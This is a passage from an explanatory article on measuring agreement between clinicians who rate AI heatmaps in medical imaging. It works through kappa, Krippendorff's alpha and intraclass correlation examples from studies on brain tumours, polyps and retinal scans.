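P is the share of pairs that match exactly, and P_e is the share that would match by chance. Only one of the 12 pairs matches, the two 2s for heatmap 3, so P is 0.083. To get P_e, we square each score's share of all the ratings and add the squares. Among the 12 ratings, 6 appears three times, 8, 7, 5 and 2 appear twice each, and 4 appears once, which gives 26/144, or 0.18. Kappa is therefore −0.12, which means the clinicians give identical scores less often than chance would predict, even though they all agree on which heatmap is worst.

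Correcting for chance can lower the score a lot when one answer is much more common than the others. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two observers answer 0 or 1 for ten items and agree on six of them. Since 14 of their 20 answers are 0, they would agree about 56% of the time by chance, and alpha is only 0.095. Nominal alpha has the same structure as Fleiss' kappa but estimates chance agreement slightly differently, which matters when there are few ratings. This difference alone is why alpha is −0.03 and kappa is −0.12 in the worked example.

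Kappa treats a 7 against an 8 as the same disagreement as a 0 against a 10. Suppose we replace both 7s in the example with 0s. Clinician A now gives heatmap 2 a 0 where the others give it 5 and 6, and clinician B gives heatmap 4 a 0 where the others give it 8 and 6. The clinicians now disagree far more, and interval alpha drops from 0.45 to −0.13, but kappa doesn't change because the same pairs match as before. Kappa makes sense for labels with no order, such as whether a heatmap marks the lung, the heart or a tube, but on a scale from 0 to 10 it discards most of the information in the ratings.

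| Coefficient | What it counts as disagreement | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency ICC | Remainder only | 0.81 |
| ICC(2,1) | Severity and remainder | 0.55 |
| Interval alpha | Squared gap in points | 0.45 |
| Ordinal alpha | Squared gap in rank | 0.36 |
| Nominal alpha | Any two scores that differ | −0.03 |
| Fleiss' kappa | Any two scores that differ | −0.12 |

When raters have only two options, all disagreements are the same size. Hicks, Storås and colleagues (2022), in *Visual explanations for polyp detection*, showed 54 medical professionals ten images of the bowel, each with a Grad-CAM heatmap and a SHAP heatmap, and asked which of the two was more helpful. The ICC for a single participant was 0.067 and Fleiss' kappa was 0.049, both of which indicate almost no agreement. Hicks and colleagues described the agreement as poor based on kappa, which measures agreement between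 individual participants, but as fair based on another ICC, 0.794, which measures the reliability of the average of all 54.

### When the heatmaps are all about as good

Heatmap 3 is the only poor one in the worked example. If the researchers had left it out, the other scores would be the same, but the coefficients would be very different.

| | All four heatmaps | Without heatmap 3 |
|---|---|---|
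| ICC(2,1) | 0.55 | 0.03 |
| Interval alpha | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Average gap between two raters | 1.8 points | 1.8 points |

The clinicians differ as much as before, but the heatmaps' mean scores are now 6, 6 and 7. V_H falls from 2.78 to 0.06, while the sum of V_R and V_E falls only from 2.25 to 2.00. ICC(2,1) is the share of the variance that comes from the heatmaps, so it is now close to zero. The negative alpha means that two scores for the same heatmap differ slightly more, on average, than two scores picked at random from the set.

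Conversely, if the researchers added a fifth heatmap of random speckle and all three clinicians gave it a 0, ICC(2,1) would rise from 0.55 to 0.82, even though the clinicians would be no better at telling the original four apart.

The same thing happens with real ratings. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, studied reviewers' scores for two sets of grant proposals, one of 72 and the other of 2,076. Across all proposals, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.37 in the smaller set and 0.34 in the larger one. Both figures fell to zero when they kept only the best proposals, fewer than about 70% of each set. They were responding to a study that had found zero reliability among 25 proposals, all of which had won funding. A later paper had cited that study as support for the view that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva and colleagues chose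 the best proposals using the same scores they analysed, which probably exaggerates the fall because it removes much of the observed spread in scores. But the same problem affects any study that looks only at good examples.

An ICC can be low when the rated heatmaps are similar in quality, as they often are in heatmap studies. Maliagkani and colleagues screened their candidate methods in an early round, which was sensible for finding the best one but removed the weak ones that raters would have easily agreed on. In the blood-cell study, most of the relevance scores were high, so if several pathologists had scored each heatmap, the ICC could easily have been low because the heatmaps differed little in quality.

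Koo and Li also warn that a low ICC may reflect a lack of variety among the items, not only poor agreement. They suggest at least 30 varied items and three raters. Even with enough items, the estimate can be wrong if there are few raters. Erosheva and colleagues show that with two or three reviewers per proposal, a standard estimation method can return exactly zero when the true reliability is higher.

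### Disagreement in points

A coefficient has no units, so it doesn't show whether two clinicians typically differ by half a point or by four. If three clinicians score four heatmaps (7, 8, 8), (8, 7, 8), (8, 8, 7) and (8, 8, 8) on a scale from 0 to 10, no two scores are more than a point apart. For most purposes these clinicians agree very well, but interval alpha is −0.22.

Researchers can avoid this confusion by reporting the spread in scale points next to the coefficient. The average gap between two raters' scores is the easiest measure to understand. Another is the standard deviation of the scores that different clinicians would give the same heatmap, which is the square root of V_R + V_E. In the worked example, removing heatmap 3 lowers this standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.4 points, while ICC(2,1) falls from 0.55 to 0.03.

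The spread of ratings is hard to interpret without the agreement coefficient, because whether a given spread is acceptable depends on how much the heatmaps differ, which the coefficient takes into account. A standard deviation of 1.5 points is small enough to tell a 2 from a 9, but too large to tell one clinician's 6 from another's 7.

### Treating the steps as equal

The ICC and interval alpha, like a mean, treat every step on the scale as the same size, although clinicians' scores are ordinal, so only their order is certain. Both also square the difference between scores, so a 2-point disagreement counts four times as much as a 1-point disagreement anywhere on the scale.

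This assumption affects the result. Suppose the clinicians regard anything from 5 upwards as usable, so that the step from 4 to 5 means as much to them as three ordinary steps. Adding 2 to every score of 5 or more reflects this. The scores stay in the same order, but ICC(2,1) falls from 0.55 to 0.49. A change of that size wouldn't matter much in most studies, but a scale with vague labels or a strong dividing line in the middle could produce a bigger one.

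Statisticians differ on which kinds of data suit the ICC. Liljequist and colleagues restrict it to results that a real number can meaningfully represent, and their model assumes that heatmap effects and remainders follow a bell-shaped curve. Scores that pile up at the top of a 5-point scale, as in the blood-cell study, don't fit that assumption well. Ten Hove and colleagues accept ICCs for discrete as well as continuous data, and Hicks and colleagues call the ICC one of the most common ways to examine agreement on ordinal variables.

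Ordinal alpha doesn't assume that the steps on a scale are equal, but it does assume that the distance between two scores depends on how often the clinicians used the scores in between. In the worked example, the scores 2 and 4 are 2 points apart, and so are 5 and 7. Under ordinal alpha, the distance from 5 to 7 is more than three times the distance from 2 to 4, because the clinicians gave three 6s and no 3s. These distances can change when the researchers add more heatmaps. For a scale with many steps, it is reasonable to report both interval and ordinal alpha and to worry only if they lead to different conclusions.

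### Cut-offs

Researchers often treat an alpha of 0.667 as the minimum for tentative conclusions and 0.8 as the minimum for firmer ones. At 0.667, raters disagree a third as much as they would by chance. The choice of 0.667 as a cutoff is a convention and does not follow from the mathematics.

Authors also use different cut-offs to label ICC values, so the same value can get three different labels. Koo and Li call values below 0.5 poor, 0.5 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 good and above 0.9 excellent. Erosheva and colleagues quote bands that the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti proposed in 1994, with cut-offs at 0.4, 0.6 and 0.75, and describe them as rules of thumb. The bands that Hicks and colleagues used are stricter, with "fair" starting at 0.70.

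| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti | Hicks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Poor | Fair | Below fair |
| 0.55 | Moderate | Fair | Below fair |
| 0.72 | Moderate | Good | Fair |
| 0.76 | Good | Excellent | Fair |
| 0.92 | Excellent | Excellent | Excellent |

Koo and Li acknowledge that no standard values exist for acceptable reliability. They also recommend applying their labels to the 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, rather than to the single estimate. In the worked example, which has only three raters and four heatmaps, that interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.95, so the agreement could be anywhere from poor to excellent by their labels.

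A fixed cut-off also ignores how the choice of heatmaps affects the ICC. With the same three clinicians rating the same way, the ICC would be below Koo and Li's 0.5 cut-off without heatmap 3, above it with heatmap 3, and in the "good" range with the random speckle added. Liljequist and colleagues argue that whether an ICC is high enough should depend on what the measurement is for. A hospital that let one clinician's score decide whether to show a heatmap to colleagues would need a much higher ICC(2,1) than a laboratory that wanted a rough idea of which methods to drop.

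## How far clinicians disagree about the same heatmap, and why

Doctors who answer the same question about the same heatmap can give it very different scores. Some misread the colours, some mark more strictly than others, and some want the heatmap for a different purpose.

### Neurosurgeons scoring brain scans

Jin and colleagues asked neurosurgeons to rate how closely the highlighted areas of a heatmap matched their clinical judgement. The heatmaps were for a model that sorted gliomas, a common type of brain tumour, into lower-grade and high-grade. The model used four MRI sequences, which are versions of a scan that bring out different features of the tissue. Each surgeon watched a video that moved through the scan slice by slice, then scored the heatmap. The scale seems to have run to 100, since one surgeon mentioned giving a heatmap 75 out of 100.

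Six surgeons took part in this pilot, and 30 took part in the later study by Jin and colleagues. Agreement was low in both.

| | Pilot | Later study |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeons who took part | 6 | 30 |
| Heatmaps | At most 32 | 55 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.16 | 0.528 |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.017 | 0.009 |

Jin and colleagues don't say how many surgeons scored each heatmap, so the later figures may not rest on 30 scores for each one. They correlated the surgeons' average scores with a computed score and reported 53 degrees of freedom. That is two fewer than the number of heatmaps compared, which makes 55 heatmaps. The pilot used 16 attribution methods on two scans, or 32 heatmaps at most, so the later study must have included new ones. With 55 to rate, each surgeon may well have scored only some of them.

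Jin and colleagues also don't say which form of alpha they used, but their 0.528 can't be nominal alpha if it comes from the same ratings as their Fleiss' kappa of 0.009. For N ratings, nominal alpha exceeds Fleiss' kappa by only (1 − κ)/N. Fifty-five heatmaps with at least two scores each make at least 110 ratings, so nominal alpha would be 0.02 or less. The 0.528 would have to come from a version that weights disagreements by size, such as ordinal or interval alpha.

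The kappa is less alarming than it looks, because few pairs of scores will match exactly on a scale with 100 steps.

If the alpha was the interval version, the average squared difference between two surgeons' scores for the same heatmap in the later study was 47% of that between two scores picked at random from the whole set. Taking the square root, the typical difference was 69% as large. Suppose two random scores typically differ by 35 points. Two surgeons scoring the same heatmap would then typically differ by 24 points in the later study and by 32 in the pilot, almost as much as two random scores. Jin and colleagues don't explain why alpha was so much higher the second time. More varied heatmaps would have raised it even if the surgeons were no more consistent.

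Neither coefficient gives the spread of scores on a single heatmap. The pilot's results list a mean and a standard deviation for each attribution method, on a scale from 0 to 1, but the standard deviations can't all describe the spread across six surgeons. The method called Gradient has a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.6. Six scores with that mean can't have a standard deviation much above 0.5, even if every surgeon gives a 0 or a 1. Gradient's standard deviation must come from two or three numbers, perhaps the average scores for the two scans.

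Judging by the mean scores, the surgeons apparently agreed about which heatmaps were very bad. Grad-CAM's mean rounds to 0.0, which is possible only if nearly every score was close to zero, and five other methods averaged 0.1. A mean in the middle of the scale leaves much more room for disagreement, so the surgeons probably disagreed mostly about the middling heatmaps.

### Choosing between two heatmaps of a polyp

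The 54 medical professionals surveyed by Hicks and colleagues seem at first to have disagreed even more. When they chose between Grad-CAM and SHAP heatmaps, the ICC for a single participant was only 0.067 (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.220). The participants came from eight countries and had between a few years and more than 50 years of experience. The model, which detects polyps (growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer), was correct with high confidence on seven of the ten images, correct with low confidence on one, and wrong with high confidence on two.

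Kappa can be low even when every participant prefers the same method, so the poor agreement doesn't show that participants had no consensus on which method they preferred, as Hicks and colleagues interpret it. Suppose each of the 54 participants picks Grad-CAM for eight of the ten images, with the two exceptions chosen at random. All of them clearly prefer Grad-CAM, and any two make the same choice 68% of the time on average. But kappa is about zero, because two people who each pick Grad-CAM 80% of the time would match that often by chance.

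Answers to another question in the same survey fit this interpretation better than a lack of consensus. Asked which explanation would be useful in clinical practice, 30 participants chose only Grad-CAM, three chose only SHAP, 14 wanted both, four would have accepted either, and three thought neither would be useful.

The low ICC shows only that the choice depended little on the image. Differences in how much participants generally favoured one method can't explain the low value. The published test statistic gives (4.852 − 1) / (4.852 + 53) = 0.067 using the formula for the consistency ICC, which ignores such differences. The remaining explanations are that participants reacted differently to particular images or chose inconsistently.

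### Five gastroenterologists, five kinds of explanation

Storås, Dreyer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection*, collected written opinions instead of scores. They sent a questionnaire to five gastroenterologists, all highly experienced and familiar with machine learning, about a model that labels images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. It covered five kinds of explanation:

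- Grad-CAM heatmaps.
- Concept heatmaps, which show separately where the model responded to a particular concept, such as "polyp" or "instrument".
- Concept scores, which show how much a concept matters for a whole class of images.
- Prototype maps, which group similar predictions and show a typical image for each group.
- Prototype tables, which show how much each concept matters for each group.

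The table below gives each gastroenterologist's overall impression.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM heatmaps | Positive | Positive | Mixed | Negative | Positive |
| Concept heatmaps | Negative | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |
| Concept scores | Positive | Positive | Negative | Negative | Positive |
| Prototype maps | Positive | Positive | Negative | For developers | Positive |
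| Prototype tables | Positive | Positive | Negative | For developers | Positive |

"For developers" means that the gastroenterologist thought the explanation was useful to people building the model. The gastroenterologists were not unanimous on any of the five explanations. Of the table's 50 pairs of verdicts on the same explanation, 17 match, while about 21 would match by chance. If "for developers" counts as positive, 23 match, while about 26 would by chance. Twenty-five verdicts are too few to measure agreement precisely, but they show no sign that the gastroenterologists shared a view of which explanations were better.

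Even gastroenterologists 1 and 2, whose verdicts are identical, made different final choices. One preferred Grad-CAM and the other the prototype tables.

### Strict and lenient raters

Some of this disagreement looks like differences in how severe the raters are. Gastroenterologist 5 liked all the explanations, while gastroenterologist 4 wanted none during clinical procedures. But severity can't account for the difference between gastroenterologists 1 and 3. Gastroenterologist 1 disliked only the concept heatmaps, which were the only explanation that gastroenterologist 3 clearly liked.

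Severity could easily have affected the neurosurgeons' scores too. The surgeon who gave 75 called the heatmap "not bad" but did not give full marks because of one fault. A colleague with the same opinion might start from zero, add marks for what the heatmap gets right, and stop at 50. This difference would count as disagreement in alpha, and Jin and colleagues did not report ICCs that would show how large such differences were.

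A rater's attitude to AI may be one source of severity, though the evidence is weak. The neurosurgery pilot included only one sceptic, too few to compare with the four surgeons who were positive about AI. Gastroenterologist 4 was reluctant to receive explanations during a procedure, which fits the idea, but a doctor could be enthusiastic about AI and still feel that way. Hicks and colleagues suspect that people already interested in AI were more likely to take part in their survey. If so, the survey had few sceptics, and any effect of scepticism would be hard to see.

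### Different ideas of what a good heatmap does

One neurosurgeon in the later study would not trust a system that relied on areas outside the tumour, but said of a heatmap marking such areas, "I would be very reassured that the system is telling me that." The surgeon could rate this heatmap low because the marked areas don't match clinical judgement, or high because it exposes a bad model. The question's wording favours the low score, but a busy rater may instead answer whether the heatmap is good in general.

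Participants in the polyp survey also had different uses in mind. One liked Grad-CAM because it helped to identify important areas, which treats the heatmap as a way to find polyps. Another noticed that the red colour didn't appear where the polyp was and doubted that the program could identify polyps, which treats the heatmap as a way to check the model. These two people would agree about a heatmap that highlighted the polyp. If it highlighted healthy tissue instead, the first would find it useless, but the second might find it very informative.

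Some participants misunderstood the heatmaps. In the SHAP heatmaps, one colour marked regions that supported the model's prediction and another marked regions that opposed it. One participant wanted the colours swapped, so that red would stand for disease and green for healthy tissue. But when the model predicts that there is no polyp, the supporting regions are the ones that look healthy, so neither colour can always stand for disease.

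The survey began with a short introduction to both methods, but that evidently wasn't enough for everyone. One participant said SHAP was harder to understand but that "after a while you get a hang of it". Someone who learned to read SHAP only on the seventh image would have judged the first six on a different basis from the last three.

### Different views of which signs matter

Clinicians can also disagree about what a heatmap should mark. One neurosurgeon in the pilot spent 90% of the reading time on the sequence taken with a contrast dye and 2% on each of the others. The heatmap that scored 75 marked the tumour well on a sequence called FLAIR, but the surgeon wanted it to prioritise the contrast sequence.

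Suppose a heatmap puts 20% of its colour inside the tumour on the contrast sequence, 90% on FLAIR, and 40% and 30% on the other two. Three surgeons who each score it by taking a weighted average of these percentages can reach quite different scores if they weight the sequences differently.

| How the surgeon weights the sequences | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 90 for the contrast sequence, 2 for each of the others | 22 |
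| Contrast sequence and FLAIR equally, nothing for the others | 55 |
| All four equally | 45 |

The surgeons read scans differently, so their scores for the heatmap differ by up to 33 points. This happens even though they agree about where the tumour is and how well each part of the heatmap fits it, are equally strict, and have made no mistakes.

The pilot's averages are consistent with surgeons caring about the sequences. Three of the attribution methods, including Grad-CAM, could only give all four sequences the same heatmap. Their ratings averaged 0.0, 0.1 and 0.1. This is only suggestive, because three methods that did distinguish between the sequences also averaged 0.1.

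Disagreement about the diagnosis probably affects heatmap ratings less for gliomas than for chest X-rays. Two surgeons who disagree about whether a tumour is high-grade or lower-grade will both expect the heatmap to highlight it. But a radiologist who suspects pneumonia on a chest X-ray and one who suspects an enlarged heart will expect highlighting in different places, so they will also disagree about the heatmap.

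*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, the study of a muscle disease, used a design that can directly measure disagreement about signs of disease. Seven radiologists marked the regions they considered relevant on five MRI scans, and the researchers compared these marks with a senior radiologist's outlines and with the model's heatmaps. Experts could disagree about such scans because diseased muscle, blood vessels and joint fluid all look bright in one type of image.

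If two radiologists mark the same muscles but react differently to a heatmap, something other than the signs must explain the difference. Testing this would require a score from each radiologist for each heatmap. The muscle study instead asked how satisfied the radiologists were with the explanations overall, so a neutral radiologist may have liked some of the five heatmaps and disliked others.

### Heatmaps that are partly right

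Most heatmaps are partly right, and raters may differ in how much they forgive the errors. In the neurosurgery pilot, surgeons seem to have minded stray colour outside the tumour more than gaps in the colour inside it. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.43 with the share of a heatmap's colour that fell inside the tumour, and of 0.26 with the overlap between heatmap and tumour. Stray colour lowers both measures, but gaps lower only the overlap.

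The difference may not mean much, because the average overlap with the tumour was between 0.02 and 0.08 for every attribution method. Few heatmaps can have covered the tumour closely, so surgeons had little chance to give a high rating to one that did.

These correlations use average scores, so they can't show whether some surgeons lowered their scores for stray colour more than others did. Comments from the polyp survey suggest that people do vary. One participant called Grad-CAM "sensitive but less specific", as doctors say of a test that rarely misses a disease but often raises false alarms. Another said that it "pinpoints exactly what it is reacting to". Both comments could describe the same broad red patch, half on the polyp and half on the healthy tissue around it.

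### Experience

There is little evidence that the disagreement comes from differences in experience. All five gastroenterologists were highly experienced, and they disagreed about every explanation, so recruiting only experts may not remove the disagreement.

The neurosurgery pilot is harder to interpret. Its six raters were five trainees and a fellow, who was at a further stage of specialist training. They had practised neurosurgery for an average of 3.2 years (SD 2.6). Alpha was only 0.16, and disagreement between senior consultants and trainees cannot explain this, because no senior consultants took part. Differences in experience could still have contributed, though, because a surgeon in the first year of training has seen far fewer brain scans than one in the sixth.

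Hicks and colleagues studied participants with the widest range of experience and grouped some of the answers by years in medicine. In every group, participants tended to say that Grad-CAM increased their trust in the model more than SHAP did, so the preference apparently didn't depend on seniority. The published coefficients pool all 54 participants, so they don't show whether senior doctors agree with one another more than junior doctors do.

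Knowledge of AI may matter more than clinical experience when a heatmap is hard to read. Several participants in the polyp survey found SHAP confusing, but others thought it made more sense because it was closer to how the model had learned from its data. The neurosurgeons in the pilot also differed in their knowledge of AI. Three could write computer code, though not for AI, one used AI tools in daily life or work, and two had only heard of AI. Nobody has reported how these three groups' scores compare.

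### Mistakes and different needs

Jin and colleagues conclude from their coefficients that doctors' judgement of heatmap quality could be very subjective. "Subjective" here covers both misreadings of the heatmap and differences in what doctors need from it. If a participant reads a colour as "disease" when it means "supports the prediction", the resulting score doesn't measure the heatmap's quality. But a surgeon who relies on the contrast sequence has given useful information about what that surgeon needs.

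Doctors' needs differ even within one specialty. Gastroenterologist 3 would use Grad-CAM to find abnormalities and concept heatmaps to characterise them. One participant in the polyp survey said there was no time to check an explanation during a colonoscopy, and another wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work. These doctors would give the same heatmap different scores depending on the setting they had in mind. If the question doesn't specify a setting, each rater has to choose one, and some of the disagreement will come from raters choosing different settings.

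A more precise question would remove the disagreement that comes from clinicians imagining different uses for the heatmap. "How helpful would this heatmap be for finding polyps during a colonoscopy?" names the task that "Which heatmap is more helpful?" leaves them to imagine. Disagreement in answers to the precise question would be more worrying, since it would mean that doctors doing the same job can't agree on what helps them.

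Storås and colleagues suggest that future research could tailor explanations to each practitioner's preferences. This makes sense for a doctor who wants more detail to characterise polyps, but a doctor who prefers a heatmap because of a misunderstanding would keep getting heatmaps they misread. Hicks and colleagues suspect that their participants preferred Grad-CAM for fairly superficial reasons, and they recommend training doctors to interpret explanations.

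Training could also help to separate disagreement caused by misreading the heatmap from disagreement caused by different clinical needs. If researchers explained the colours again, with examples, and the raters' scores then moved closer together, misunderstanding was part of the reason they had disagreed. The surgeon who relies on the contrast sequence would have no reason to change their score, because it reflects a clinical need.

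### The same rater, twice

Some of the disagreement may come from individual raters scoring inconsistently rather than from differences of opinion. The coefficients in these studies can't show how much.

How much a surgeon's own scores vary for the same heatmap would change how we read the neurosurgeons' results. In the illustration, two surgeons typically differ by 24 points on the same heatmap. If one surgeon's first and second scores typically differ by 12 points, inconsistency accounts for a quarter of the disagreement, measured in squared points (144 out of 576). The rest reflects differences in how harshly the surgeons score, or stable differences of opinion that might be worth investigating. If the two scores typically differ by 20 points, inconsistency accounts for 69% of the disagreement (400 out of 576), and the surgeons may hold much the same views.

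Either is plausible. A 3D heatmap on four sequences is a lot to take in, and the pilot survey lasted an hour, including the introduction to the model. If each surgeon scored all 32 heatmaps, they had less than two minutes for each. Scores given at that speed could easily shift by 10 or 20 points.

Hicks and colleagues showed participants a summary of their answers at the end and let them change their choices. This doesn't test whether raters are consistent, because participants could leave their earlier answers as they were. A proper check has to show the same heatmap again without the old score, after enough other images for the rater to have forgotten it. Adding six repeats to a survey of 32 heatmaps would take a surgeon about ten more minutes.

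## What averaging over a panel can and cannot show

Researchers usually deal with disagreement between clinicians by averaging their scores. How much this helps depends on what they want the average for.

A panel of clinicians can be large enough to rank two attribution methods but too small to judge a single heatmap. If 20 clinicians score Grad-CAM and SHAP heatmaps for 50 scans, each method's mean is the average of 1,000 scores, so one clinician's odd reaction to one heatmap hardly affects it. When the question is whether to show one patient's heatmap to the treating doctor, the average would come from only 20 scores, and in a hospital more likely from one or two.

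### The reliability of a mean

ICC(2,k), the intraclass correlation for the mean score of k clinicians, is:

ICC(2,k) = V_H / (V_H + (V_R + V_E) / k)

The variance in scores again has three parts: differences between heatmaps (V_H), differences in raters' severity (V_R) and the remainder (V_E). Averaging the scores of k clinicians leaves V_H unchanged but divides V_R and V_E by k, because one clinician's leniency partly cancels another's strictness. In the earlier example with three clinicians and four heatmaps, V_H was 2.78 and V_R + V_E was 2.25. ICC(2,1), for one clinician's score, was 0.55. ICC(2,k), for the average of all three, is 2.78 / (2.78 + 2.25 / 3), or 0.79.

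The Spearman–Brown formula gives the same answer without the separate variances. If r is the reliability of one rater's score, the reliability of the mean of k raters is:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.55 and k = 3, this is 1.65 / 2.10, or 0.79 again.

Koo and Li advise researchers to report the version that matches how people will use the scores. A hospital that plans to rely on one radiologist's opinion should look at the single-rater figure of 0.55, even if the study had three raters. The two versions can differ greatly, as in the polyp survey by Hicks and colleagues, where the formula turns 0.067 for one participant into 0.79 for all 54.

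### How many raters are enough

In *Performance Evaluation of Open-Source Large Language Models for Assisting Pathology Report Writing* (Kawai, Sakashita and colleagues, 2026), seven language models explained 23 Japanese pathology reports for a new trainee doctor. Five pathologists scored each explanation without knowing which model had written it. Scores ran from 1 (does not work as an explanation) to 5 (usable without revision and free of medical errors). A heatmap study might need more or fewer raters, because these explanations were written text.

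Kawai and colleagues calculated the ICCs separately for each language model. The highest values among the pathologists were 0.138 for one rater and 0.444 for the mean of five. Starting from 0.138, the formula gives (5 × 0.138) / (1 + 4 × 0.138) = 0.69 / 1.552, or 0.44, for five raters. Three clinicians from other specialties also scored the explanations. Their highest values were 0.226 for one rater and 0.466 for the mean of three, for which the formula gives 0.47.

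Rearranging the formula shows how many raters a target reliability requires:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

When r = 0.138, a reliability of 0.8 requires a panel of k = 25. The other six language models had lower ICCs, so they would need larger panels to reach the same reliability.

| Raters averaged | Pathologists (r = 0.138) | Clinicians (r = 0.226) | Worked example (r = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
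| 3 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 25 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

The figure of 25 is uncertain. If we ignore differences in severity, an ICC of 0.138 from five raters and 23 cases has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0 to 0.36. Seven or eight pathologists would be enough if the true ICC were 0.36, but no panel would be large enough if it were 0.

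The formula also assumes that the extra raters resemble the first ones. *A standard for test reliability in group research* gives the example of parents rating their own child, where the calculation is pointless because a researcher can't recruit more parents. A researcher could recruit another 20 pathologists, but 25 specialists in a rare muscle disease may be hard to find. When the raters come from one pool, the prediction works well. In *Better Together*, a study of how people score intelligence reports, the average reliability for two raters was 0.498, from which the formula predicts 0.88 for 15 raters. The measured average for 15 was 0.897.

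The pathologists may have been able to rank the language models despite the low ICCs. Each ICC is calculated from ratings of 23 explanations by one model, and those explanations may have been similar in quality. Five raters who can't reliably tell one model's better explanations from its worse ones might still agree that another model is much worse overall.

### Fourteen clinicians and 13 methods

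Singh, Jothi Balaji and colleagues (2021) published an early ranking of heatmap methods in *Evaluation of Explainable Deep Learning Methods for Ophthalmic Diagnosis*. They used OCT scans, which show a cross-section of the retina, and a classifier that classified 99.3% of its test images correctly. Ten ophthalmologists and four optometrists rated heatmaps from 13 attribution methods on 60 scans, 20 for each of three diseases. The scale ran from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully relevant).

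Deep Taylor, which traces the classifier's output back through the network with a mathematical approximation at each step, had the highest median rating, 3.85. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method, came second. Integrated gradients, a common choice for retinal images, had a median of 2.5.

Singh and colleagues describe Deep Taylor as considerably ahead of guided backpropagation, and they note that most methods' ratings were concentrated around the median. They report neither a statistical test nor an interval for the difference between the two methods, so we cannot tell how reliable the lead is.

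To get the 3.85, the researchers subtracted each clinician's mean from that clinician's scores and rescaled the results to run from 0 to 5. This removes differences in how severely clinicians rate, which helps in ranking the methods, but the scores no longer have the scale's original meaning. If the researchers rescaled each clinician's scores separately, as their description suggests, a clinician who gave nothing above a 2 would still have a top score of 5. The 3.85 therefore shows that Deep Taylor did well compared with the other 12 methods, not that clinicians found its heatmaps 77% relevant.

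Singh and colleagues measured agreement with rank correlations, which show how similarly two clinicians ranked the heatmaps. Most were around 0.5 and the highest was 0.76. Two were slightly negative, and both involved the same optometrist, who had relatively little experience with OCT. These correlations pool all 13 methods, so they probably overstate how well clinicians agree about individual heatmaps. Two clinicians who both disliked the noisiest methods would have a positive correlation even if they disagreed about which of Deep Taylor's heatmaps were best.

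### Twenty-one specialists and three methods

Maliagkani and colleagues also used OCT scans but compared only three methods. TRAST, their own method, highlights parts of a scan that the network represents differently from the scan as a whole. Grad-CAM++ is the variant of Grad-CAM mentioned earlier, and CGFM combines Grad-CAM with a map similar to TRAST. Twenty-one ophthalmologists scored all three heatmaps for each of ten scans on a scale from 0 to 4.

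| | TRAST | Grad-CAM++ | CGFM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 2.49 | 1.67 | 1.41 |
| Median score | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Middle half of the scores | 2 to 3 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| Share of scores that were 3 or 4 | 61.0% | 24.3% | 20.5% |

TRAST clearly ranked first, but 39% of its scores were 2 or lower. A doctor who chose it for its ranking would still often see a heatmap that a specialist had not rated favourably.

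To test the ranking, the researchers averaged each specialist's scores for each method and applied a Friedman test, which checks whether the specialists ranked the methods more similarly than expected by chance (p = 0.00077). In pairwise tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, the specialists rated TRAST above CGFM (p = 0.0006) and Grad-CAM++ (p = 0.010). The difference between Grad-CAM++ and CGFM was borderline (p = 0.051).

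Maliagkani and colleagues give no ICC, alpha or kappa for this panel, but they do report a Kendall's W of 0.34 as an effect size. W also measures agreement. It is 1 if all the raters rank the methods identically and 0 if their rankings cancel out. With 21 raters, a W of 0.34 means an average rank correlation of (21 × 0.34 − 1) / 20, or 0.31, between two specialists. From this, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.90 for the whole panel's average ranking. Two panels of 21 would therefore probably agree about which method was better on these ten scans, even though two specialists picked at random could easily disagree.

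### Other raters, scans, diseases and models

The Friedman test treats the panel as a sample, so it supports a conclusion about other ophthalmologists like them. The panel had seven retina specialists, seven general ophthalmologists and seven trainees. The groups' scores did not differ significantly, but with seven people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. Retina specialists tended to give Grad-CAM++ higher scores than the other two groups did.

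The test treats the ten scans as given, so it doesn't show whether TRAST would win on different ones. The uncertainty in the average gap between two methods has three parts:

variance of the average gap = A/n + B/k + C/(nk)

Here n is the number of scans and k the number of raters. A is how much the gap varies from scan to scan, B is how much it varies from rater to rater, and C covers everything else. Adding raters shrinks the second and third parts, but only adding scans shrinks A/n.

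TRAST's lead over Grad-CAM++ averaged 0.82 points across the ten scans and ranged from 0 to 1.38. If the scans are a random sample, the 95% interval for its average lead with the same 21 raters on similar scans is about 0.5 to 1.1 points. Its first place therefore looks secure for scans of this kind.

Four of the specialists scored another 20 scans, and TRAST again had the highest mean (2.33, against 1.53 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.20 for CGFM). Grad-CAM++ scored higher than TRAST on five of the 20. None of the pairwise tests was significant, but with four raters these tests cannot produce a p-value below 0.125, however strongly the raters agree.

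Which method came second depended on the disease. Grad-CAM++ scored higher than CGFM on all four main-form scans that showed either a hole in the centre of the retina or swelling caused by diabetes. CGFM scored higher on all four that showed either abnormal new blood vessels or drusen (small deposits under the retina). For the fifth disease, each method scored higher once. In a study with only drusen scans, CGFM would probably have ranked ahead of Grad-CAM++.

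Each ranking is supported only for the model it was tested on. Singh and colleagues used a convolutional network, while Maliagkani and colleagues used a transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. The two studies had no attribution methods in common, so we can't tell whether Deep Taylor would have beaten TRAST. Rankings based on computed tests have the same limitation. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) compared heatmap methods on one moderately accurate breast-MRI model and noted that the ranking might not hold for stronger models.

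### What more raters cannot repair

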